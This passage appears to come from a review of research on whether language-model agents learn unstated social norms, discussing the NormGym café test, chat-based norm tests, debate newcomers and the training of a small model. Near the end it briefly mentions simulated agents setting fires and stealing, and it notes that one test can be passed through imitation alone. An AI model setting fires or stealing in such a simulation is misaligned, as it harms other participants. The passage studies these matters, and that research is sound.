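Participants in the human study reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. The researchers did not measure how people's beliefs changed, so this is only what they remember doing. If the models' pattern is real, it matters in practice because an agent that learns only from its own violations has to break a rule before it can learn it.

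*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) found a similar weakness in a game without norms. Ten agents spent 100 rounds choosing among 25 options with different average payoffs. A simple algorithm benefited from watching its peers, mainly because it found good options sooner. Language models made poor use of the same information, but copying bad choices was not the cause.

However, models can adapt to other people's behaviour when it is easy to interpret. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) gave models transcripts of group chats and asked them to write the next message. In each chat, the members had followed an unstated norm two or three times, for example by responding to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. The chats contained no sanctions, and the researchers had removed scenarios in which another model followed the norm without seeing any examples of it.

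| Model | No mention of a norm | Told that there may be one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

(With only 38 scenarios, the smaller differences could easily be chance.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro thus adapted well to a group from a few examples of compliance, yet reached only 24.0% in NormGym, where the prompt also revealed that there was a norm. The chats were in plain text and their norms resembled the habits of real groups, while in the café the model had to reconstruct movements from pictures and coordinates. Its low result in NormGym may therefore reflect trouble reading the evidence more than a general inability to learn from others. But a model could pass the chat test by imitation alone. Scores came close to the maximum when Winiarek and colleagues instructed models to find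 similar earlier messages and copy how people had responded.

### Training a small model

Li and colleagues also tried to train normative competence into Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They used 33 rules for training and kept 17 for testing. The model trained on four exercises: reading the history of an episode and picking the rule from a list, choosing a permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the rule, and both choosing and judging moves.

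The model improved substantially at the exercises. Its accuracy at judging moves, for example, rose from 53.4% to 79.9%. But in the full café test, joint success on the unfamiliar rules rose from zero to only 13.7% (7 of 51 tests) with the combined exercise, and to no more than 3.9% with any of the others.

This is a weak result, because the unfamiliar rules closely resembled the ones used in training. For example, a model trained on clockwise walking was tested on anticlockwise walking. The trained models' beliefs also still changed very little after they saw what others did, but the exercises did little to reward revising those beliefs. When the model chose a move, it earned a small bonus for writing down any belief, right or wrong. Only the exercise of picking the rule from a list rewarded it for identifying the norm, and that exercise covered single moments instead of a whole visit. Larger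 models might also gain more, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only a small one.

### Why the two newcomer tests seem to disagree

The debate test and NormGym gave different results on imitation. In the debate groups, newcomers copied unenforced habits along with the rule. In contrast, Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the rule in their decoy test, which used eight rules the model had already mastered. In that test, the background agents all left by the same door for procedure rules, and all paused after each move for access and allocation rules. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules.

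Both failures involved a forbidden door. In one, the model interpreted the pauses as a custom of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. Although it did not write down "pause after each move", it built a false norm out of the habit, much as a debate module invented a purpose for the star symbols.

Wynn and colleagues counted how often newcomers copied a habit, while Li and colleagues checked whether the newcomer still passed and what it believed. A newcomer that paused after every move would lose only 0.1 points each time and could still pass, so a perfect pass rate does not show that it ignored the pauses. It also had little reason to copy the shared exit, because under procedure rules the task specifies which door to use. Counting the newcomer's pauses in groups with and without the habit would make the two tests easier to compare.

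Even without planted habits, NormGym's newcomers believed in many rules that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, again the judge, split each final belief into separate rules. For Opus 5, 43% of these had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. Opus 5 once correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep clear. These extra rules often do no harm in the café, but they resemble the debate modules' lists of required symbols and words more closely than the decoy result suggests.

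The tests also used different models. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the debate newcomer and probably stronger than the modules that edited the newcomer's messages. Small models had almost no success in NormGym even without decoys, so the decoy test could not have included them. Running the debate test with GPT-5.6 Sol would show how much of the contrast comes from the model.

Feedback is also more specific in the café than in the debate. A red cross appears at once and marks a particular move, and a newcomer that walks on without pausing sees immediately that nothing happens. In the debate, "No response." applies to a whole message. However, everyone in the café shared the same habit, which should have made it harder to tell from a norm than the debate habits, each of which belonged to only one background agent.

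The choice of rules probably favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had already mastered these eight, and a habit might mislead it more on the other 42. It could also exaggerate the harm done by the decoys. A model with a perfect score on a rule will sometimes slip when it learns the rule again, and Li and colleagues report no second run without the habits, so the two failures may be partly chance.

Finally, NormGym's prompt mentions a norm, while the prompt for the memory-only newcomers in the debates did not. In the chat experiments, such a hint could more than double a strong model's success or make no difference, depending on the model. This makes it hard to compare the memory-only newcomers' failure in the debates with any score from the café.

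### What controlled tests leave out

In NormGym every violation draws an immediate sanction, while in real groups many draw no reaction. If each violation of a rule had only a 20% chance of drawing a reaction, ten in a row would go unpunished about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A newcomer would therefore have to track many cases before it could dismiss the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol held on to a false belief that a single observation could have refuted, so noisier sanctions would probably make the task much harder.

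It is also debatable whether the café has a norm at all. A norm depends on how a group's members react to violations, but the background agents don't react. They plan routes that comply, and the software adds the cross and the penalty. The newcomer would face the same problem if a motion sensor gave out the crosses. NormGym therefore tests whether an agent can discover a hidden rule from other agents' conduct and penalties, which is an important part of normative competence, but not whether it can recognise disapproval in a frown, a joke or a refusal to help. The debate test is slightly more realistic because the background agents themselves withhold their reasoning.

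Li and colleagues list fixed norms among the limitations of their test. Real norms change, and the models' early plateau suggests they might be slow to detect such changes. Researchers could change the rule halfway through the learning phase and count the violations before a newcomer drops the old one.

The newcomer also has no way to enforce or change a rule. Li and colleagues open their paper with a new care home employee who should follow the local rules and help enforce them, but the newcomer in the café can only move or wait. The exercise in judging others' moves comes closest to enforcement, but the researchers used it only to train the small model. Without a test of enforcement, nobody knows whether a norm would last as newcomers replaced the established members. They might all follow the rule and still let it lapse because none of them objected when somebody broke it.

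The test also cannot show how a group and its newcomers influence each other, because the neighbours are scripted and there is only one newcomer at a time. Winiarek and colleagues explain why such restrictions are useful. They end each chat after the model's reply because the result of a longer conversation would also depend on whether the others noticed a breach, how strongly they reacted and whether they gave the model another chance. Those reactions add noise to a comparison of models, but they are also how people usually learn that they have broken a norm.

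Another limitation is that NormGym's prompt tells models a violation loses 20 points, so the test shows only how they behave when given a reason to avoid sanctions. Anagnou and Salge argue that such designs cannot reveal what models treat as important when nobody assigns points. They describe a study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models sided with their peers more often under social pressure to agree, such as when the ballot was public or the peers were colleagues they would keep working with. Models may therefore act as though disapproval matters even without a stated penalty. Removing the 20-point penalty from NormGym while keeping the red crosses would test this in the café.

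Anagnou and Salge also suggest a compromise between controlled tests and open societies. Researchers could use a deployed system's logs to reconstruct an earlier state, then replay events from there with one change, such as removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another. For example, if the logs from Emergence World are complete enough, researchers could restart the mixed town just before Flora's first fire, prevent the fires in half of the replays, and compare how often Kade steals in each half.
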